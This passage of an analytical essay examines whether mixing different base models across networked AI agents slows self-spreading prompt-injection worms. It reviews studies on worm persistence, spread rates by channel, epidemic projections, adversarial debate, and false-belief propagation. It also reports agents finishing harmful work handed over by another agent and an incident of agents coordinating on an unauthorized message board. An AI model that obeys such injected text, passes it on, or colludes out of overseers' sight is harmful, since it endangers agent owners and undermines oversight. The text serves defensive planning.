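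In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for long-running agents with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran 450 trials on each of five base models, all in an isolated network. A trial counted as a full success if the worm survived a restart of the target agent, ran its harmful command and then appeared in the agent's messages to others. The worm could spread through direct messages, web pages or shared add-on packages.

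| Base model | Full success | Passed the worm on | Full success by direct message | Full success by add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The second column of figures matters more for spread than the first, because an agent can pass the worm on without running the harmful command. The models differ widely when the worm arrives by direct message, but when it arrives in an add-on, four of the five are within four percentage points of one another. A defender who mixed those four would gain almost nothing against worms that arrive in add-ons.

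Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the worm spread along chains of up to five agents. It reached an average of 4.8 agents through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages, where the text became less effective each time a model rewrote it.

They then projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each of which contacts five others per cycle. Multiplying five by the full success rate gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent for Minimax and 2.0 for Kimi. Using the rate at which agents passed the worm on instead would raise Kimi's figure to 2.75. If owners clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, the infection settles at 95% to 97% of the population, and even if they clean half, it settles at 37% to 58%. They expect slower spread in practice, since real channels carry other traffic and people may notice odd requests.

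The projection assumes a homogeneous network in which every agent has the same number of contacts, and each curve uses a single success rate. The projection doesn't specify which agents talk to each other, so it cannot show any benefit from where different models are placed.

An agent's platform may work more like a software variant than its base model does. When Zhang and colleagues tested the worm on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform, the platform's security scanner blocked the original harmful commands in every attempt. After they adapted the worm, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% by the same route on OpenClaw with the same base model. An attacker targeting both platforms therefore has to do extra work, much like developing a second exploit for a second software variant.

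Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found less of a barrier. Their worm infected chains of three agents on each of three unnamed platforms, and one chain that crossed between platforms, without any platform-specific changes. They also report that it worked 100% of the time on two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how agents are built. The 100% is hard to interpret because their tables don't give the number of trials, and the spread from 0.40 to 0.84 in *AgentWorm* suggests that the model matters. But since one worm crossed between platforms, a defender cannot count on different platforms as separate colors.

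### From two colors to a table of probabilities

A coloring algorithm treats an edge as open if its two ends have the same color and closed if they don't. For agents, a planner needs a table of transmission probabilities for every pair of models, in each direction.

Suppose every agent has four neighbors, and an infected agent infects a neighbor on the same model with probability 0.6. If all agents run one model, each infected agent infects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 others on average. If two equally common models are placed at random, an agent has on average two neighbors on its own model and two on the other. If the graph allows a proper coloring with two colors, alternating the models puts all four neighbors on the other model. The table gives the average number of new infections per infected agent for two values of the probability of infecting a neighbor on the other model.

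| Probability between unlike models | All agents alike | Two models at random | Two models alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

An infection tends to grow if the figure is above 1. In the first row, alternation contains the infection but random placement does not. In the second row, neither contains it, and even a perfect coloring lowers the figure by only a sixth.

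Alternation works here only if the unlike probability is below 0.25, since four times 0.25 is 1. Above that value, adding more models does not help either, because the infection can sustain itself even when all neighbors differ. Below it, random placement can also stop the infection if there are enough models. With an unlike probability of 0.1, four equally common models placed at random give 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so they stop the infection as two alternating models do.

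On a fixed graph, every figure falls by a quarter because one of an agent's four neighbors is the one that infected it. The figure for random placement in the first row then becomes 1.05, which is still slightly too high.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, write down the general form of this calculation. For an infected agent on model *a* and recipients on model *b*, they define

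*K*(*b*, *a*) = (λ(*a*→*b*) / γ(*a*)) × *q*(*a*→*b*).

Here λ is the rate at which the infected agent sends material to agents on model *b*, γ is the rate at which it recovers or someone shuts it down, and *q* is the average probability that a recipient takes up the harmful behavior. The fraction is the number of contacts during one infection. The infection can grow if the largest eigenvalue of *K* is above 1, just as the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix set the threshold for software worms.

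The probability of infection between two models can differ by direction, so the effect of alternating them depends on both probabilities. If model A infects B with probability *x* and B infects A with probability *y*, an infection on an alternating graph with four neighbors per agent grows by a factor of 4√(*xy*) per step. A low probability in one direction can offset a high one in the other.

The probability for each edge has to cover the whole time that an agent stays infected. If each message had an independent 10% chance of success, ten messages would have a 65% chance of at least one success. In *AgentWorm*, allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate against Kimi from 0.22 to 0.40, and against DeepSeek from 0.54 to 0.78. The rate against GLM-5 rose only from 0.48 to 0.56, although three independent attempts would have given 0.86. So a model that resists the first attempt often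 resists later ones too, but a planner still can't use the single-message rate for an edge.

### Do unlike models protect each other?

No experiment has produced such a table for a worm. *AgentWorm* gives one rate per model, not one for each pair of models. Several studies of mixed groups offer evidence about the missing entries, and most of them suggest that the probability of spread between different models is far from zero.

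Wu and colleagues effectively measured one row. They had a Qwen model with weakened refusals begin a prohibited task in each of 20 scenarios and stop just before the harmful step. They then handed the unfinished work to another agent with the message "Continue". For comparison, they gave the second agent the harmful request directly.

| Recipient | Harm after a direct request | Harm after taking over Qwen's work |
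|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20% | 55% |

On normal tasks the same models did harm in 0% to 5% of scenarios. In the right-hand column, Qwen's work carried over best to another Qwen. Differences in how readily each recipient does harm explain this at least as well as a special effect of likeness, which would support coloring. The receiving Qwen model also complied with 90% of the direct requests, which involved no other agent, and the inherited work added only 5 percentage points for it, compared with 30 to 45 for the unlike models. Each condition had one run of 20 scenarios, so small differences mean little. The study covers a single handoff, so it did not observe an outbreak.

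Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues come closest to a full table in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), though for opinions rather than attacks. They used seven models from four families and three tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. Two models first answered separately. When they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation, then answered again. The influence score is the average shift toward the other's answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete change. Most scores were above 0.5.

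The outcome depended more on the model that received the message than on the one that sent it. Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across receivers and 0.10 across senders, so the variance across receivers was about 3.6 times as large. Model size was a poor predictor of the outcome, since small models often influenced large ones. Consistency was also a poor predictor. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for about 98% of the sarcasm items, yet it scored 0.89 as a receiver on that task.

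OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less open to influence from different models than from another copy of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more open. Replacing every second agent in a Llama network with a different model could therefore make the remaining Llama agents easier to influence. However, two copies of a model disagree only on items where its answers vary. This weakens the comparison, because the same-model pairs faced a different set of items from most of the mixed pairs.

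The scores also depend heavily on direction. On the sarcasm task, Qwen 72B moved Llama 70B by 0.53, while Llama moved Qwen by only 0.13. If these were transmission probabilities, alternating the two models with four neighbors each would give 4 × √(0.53 × 0.13), or about 1.05, which is almost low enough to contain the spread. But when Laustsen and colleagues left the receiver's own earlier answer out of the prompt, Llama's influence on Qwen rose to 0.76, while Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53. The same placement then gives about 2.5, so a small change in what an agent keeps from earlier rounds can undo the benefit of a low score.

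### Debates, panels and shared beliefs

No agent in *Peer Influence* was trying to mislead the others. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate hard mathematics problems for five rounds and, in some runs, told one of them to argue for a wrong answer. They counted the honest agents' answer changes after the first round and calculated the share that were harmful, meaning that the new answer was wrong. The honest agents in the table ran Llama-3.1-70B.

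| Third agent | Honest agents' answers that changed | Share of changes that were harmful | Final accuracy of honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest, gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Adversarial, gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 90% | 22% |

An honest model of a different kind helped the Llama agents a great deal. With an adversarial one, the share of answer changes that were harmful returned to its original level, but the agents changed their answers more than three times as often as before. Harmful changes therefore rose from about 11% of all answers to about 40%.

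The relevant comparison for graph coloring is between adversaries that run the same model as the honest agents and adversaries that run a different one. When the honest agents ran Llama, 87% of changes were harmful with an adversary that also ran Llama, and 90% with one that ran gpt-oss. When the honest agents ran GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 73% and 76%. By this measure, running a different model from the adversary gave the honest agents no visible protection.

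A different model did help when it joined the defenders. Among problems that every honest agent had right at the start, Nilayam and colleagues counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong. This happened on 14% of problems with three honest Llama agents and 31% with two honest Llama agents and one Llama adversary. Replacing one of those two honest agents with an honest gpt-oss agent lowered the rate to 6%. With GPT-4.1 as the honest model, the same replacement lowered it from 9% to 5%. Part of the gain, however, comes from including the new agent in the count. If gpt-oss rarely gives up a correct answer, the rate falls even if the honest Llama agent beside it is no safer.

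*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a proper coloring. In one of its tasks, four agents evaluated job applicants and saw one another's scores and reasons over five rounds. The researchers gave one agent a biased instruction for two rounds and then removed it. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the instruction was removed. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different base model for each agent, rotating which one received the instruction. The bias still spread, even though the agents formed a complete graph in which no two neighbors shared a model.

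Their other two tasks gave similar results. In code generation, one agent wrote programs and four reviewed them. The researchers tried all six ways of giving the writer one of three models and the reviewers another, but certain security flaws still became more common from round to round. In peer review of scientific papers, they rotated three models among the author, the reviewers and the agent that summarized the discussion, but the gaps between the scores of different research fields still widened. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that models from different families share many blind spots, much as separate software products can contain the same faulty library. Because all the agents worked from a common pool of comments, the study does not show how well mixing models would work on a sparse graph, where an infection has to cross several edges in turn.

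In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected all the agents to one another, arranged them as a tree, or split them into two communities. Each network had five honest agents and one that promoted a made-up claim, such as the existence of a product that no company sells. The researchers tested 540 claims on ten models. When asked alone, the models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds of messages, between 34% and 96% of honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and the graph.

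For most models, the shape of the graph changed final acceptance by only a few points. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with 47% acceptance in the fully connected network and 34% in the two communities. The differences were probably small partly because all the agents could also search a shared, simulated web, where agents that accepted a claim published articles supporting it. A claim could therefore reach an agent without crossing any link in the graph. Claims also spread when the source used a different model, as a small Qwen model persuaded honest agents on other models.

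The shared network also makes the problem harder to fix. When the source stopped after five rounds, acceptance stayed within a percentage point of its earlier level. Sending a correction to every agent worked much better, reducing acceptance in one test from 84% to 28%.

### When the receiver decides

If the receiving model largely determines the outcome, a planner should care less about whether neighbors run the same model and more about which agents are hard to infect. For example, if two models each have a 0.6 probability of infection whatever the sender runs, alternating them gives an expected 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 new infections, the same as using one model everywhere.

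Placement matters again if one model is more resistant than the other. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for a vulnerable receiver and 0.1 for a resistant one, half the agents run each model, and every agent has four neighbors.

| Placement | Growth per step |
|---|---|
| Each model in its own part of the network | 2.4 in the vulnerable part |
| Random | 1.4 |
| Alternating | 0.98 |

On the alternating graph, an infected vulnerable agent infects 0.4 resistant neighbors on average, and each of those infects 2.4 vulnerable ones. Infections therefore multiply by 0.96 over two steps, or about 0.98 per step. The benefit comes from having a resistant agent between every two vulnerable ones. Two different vulnerable models therefore count as the same color for this purpose, but a coloring algorithm given only the models' names could just as easily put them side by side.

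Resistant models prevent the most infections at the nodes with the most links. Suppose 100 agents exchange messages only with one coordinating agent, and one of the 100 is infected. On average, the infection spreads to about 36 others if the coordinator is vulnerable and one of the other agents is resistant, but to about 6 if the coordinator is the resistant one. Many agent systems have such a coordinator, so giving it a resistant model is an easy change, and it doesn't require graph coloring.

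The measured rates suggest that model resistance alone won't stop a worm like the one in *AgentWorm*. At five contacts per cycle, even a network of only Kimi agents would have 2.0 new infections per infected agent. If each agent instead had four fixed neighbors, the worm traveled by direct message, and only the receiver's model affected the chance of infection, alternating Kimi with Minimax would give about 2.2 new infections per infected agent. A random mixture of the two would give 2.5, and Minimax alone would give 3.8.

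A model's resistance also depends on how the infection arrives. GLM-5 was less than half as easy to infect as Minimax by direct message, but practically as easy by add-on. A defender who put GLM-5 at the hubs because it resisted infection by message would gain almost no extra protection against an infected add-on.

### The same message on different models

Average rates do not show whether two models act on the same messages, which a planner needs to know. Suppose models A and B each act on half of an attacker's messages. If the messages that work on A all fail on B, alternating the two models ensures that no message spreads beyond the first agent that acts on it. If the same half works on both, alternating stops none of the messages in that half. In both cases, the average probability that a message works is 0.5 for every pair of models. Tables of shared software flaws similarly did not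 show whether one flaw was common to more than two products.

The results on false beliefs suggest that whether agents accept a claim depends a good deal on the claim itself. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 85% of honest Qwen3-8B agents accepted a claim on average, and all five accepted it in 81% of cases. If each agent had decided independently, all five would have accepted it in only 44% of cases. With GPT-5.5, 50% of agents accepted a claim on average, and all five accepted it in 43% of cases, compared with the 3% expected if they had decided independently. So usually either all the agents accepted a claim or almost none did. Some of this agreement must come from the agents persuading one another, but the content of the claim also mattered. The Qwen models accepted 98% of claims about commerce and 72% of those about mathematics.

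If every model rejects the same claims, those rejections don't help someone choose a mixture. The blind spots that Ganesh and colleagues found across model families suggest that the overlap may be large, at least for mistakes in code. A cheap, direct test would be to send one fixed set of messages to every model and record which messages work on which models, as vulnerability databases list the products each flaw affects. Coloring agents would look much more promising if the models' lists had little in common.

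### Could anyone carry out the plan?

This approach best suits a company that runs a fixed team of agents and decides which model each one uses. Cai and colleagues' method for planning such teams, UniMASO, searches for the best combination of instructions and base models, taking into account which agents read one another's output. With a coordinator at the center, it scored an average of 70.40 on five benchmarks, against 69.79 for the best system that used the strongest model throughout, and cost 85.2% less to run. A planner could add expected spread as a third aim beside quality and cost. Without it, the search may well put the same cheap model on neighboring agents, or a vulnerable one at the center.

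However, these teams are often small and densely connected, so coloring can do little for them. Agents in a group chat all read the same messages, so a proper coloring would need a different model for each agent. There are also far fewer independent model families than available models. UniMASO chose among five models, but three were versions of Qwen and two were versions of DeepSeek.

Links between agents are harder to map than cables or firewall rules. Some systems create new agents during a task, and an agent may write to different agents for different jobs. A proper coloring may therefore have many same-model edges within hours. Switching an agent to another model takes less work than installing a new operating system, so a planner could recolor more often than in a network of machines. The planner would have to retest the agents' instructions with each new model, though.

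Agents may also have links that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups that researchers use to test agents, in which separate runs are supposed to have no contact. In one, they passed information between two runs through a network connection that the software had set up by default. They also describe an incident in which OpenAI agents working on separately assigned tasks coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 participants. A board that every agent can read links each agent to all the others, so the graph becomes complete even if it was planned as sparse.

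On open platforms, thousands of owners each choose a model. They could in principle follow a local rule and avoid the models their neighbors use, as hosts do in the flipping procedure. But an owner usually cannot check which model is behind another agent's messages, and the neighbors may be strangers who change from day to day. Owners have not adopted even simpler defenses. OpenClaw has a setting that confines an agent's tools to an isolated environment, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it reduced the worm's success to zero on all four models. None of the 14 active configurations they found online had it enabled. An owner can turn on this setting without coordinating with anyone, and it does more against this worm than any mixture of the tested models could.

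Hosted models add a risk like that of the faulty CrowdStrike update, because a provider's change to a model reaches every agent that uses it. An update that made one model easier to manipulate would change that model's row and column in the transmission table, and the planner might not find out until something went wrong. Mixing providers limits how many agents one update affects, but random placement does this as well as a coloring does.

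Mixing models need not make a team of agents perform worse, which removes one of the main objections to software diversity. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones in tests of small models (7 to 8 billion parameters). They attribute this to identical agents mostly repeating each other. In their mathematical model, if each independent source has a probability α of supplying evidence that the others missed, *K* sources leave at most a fraction (1 − α)ᴷ of the original uncertainty about the answer. With α = 0.5, two independent sources leave at most a quarter of the uncertainty, while 16 copies of one source could still leave half.

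A team can get this benefit without giving an infection a path if its agents vote. Each agent answers separately and a program counts the results, so no agent reads another's output. Yang and colleagues compared voting with debate in groups that drew on three models and gave the agents different roles. With eight agents, voting scored 93.7% on school mathematics problems and debate scored 85.7%. On science questions, voting scored 86.5% and debate 85.7%. For tasks like these, a defender with several models may do better to cut the links between agents than to color the agents.
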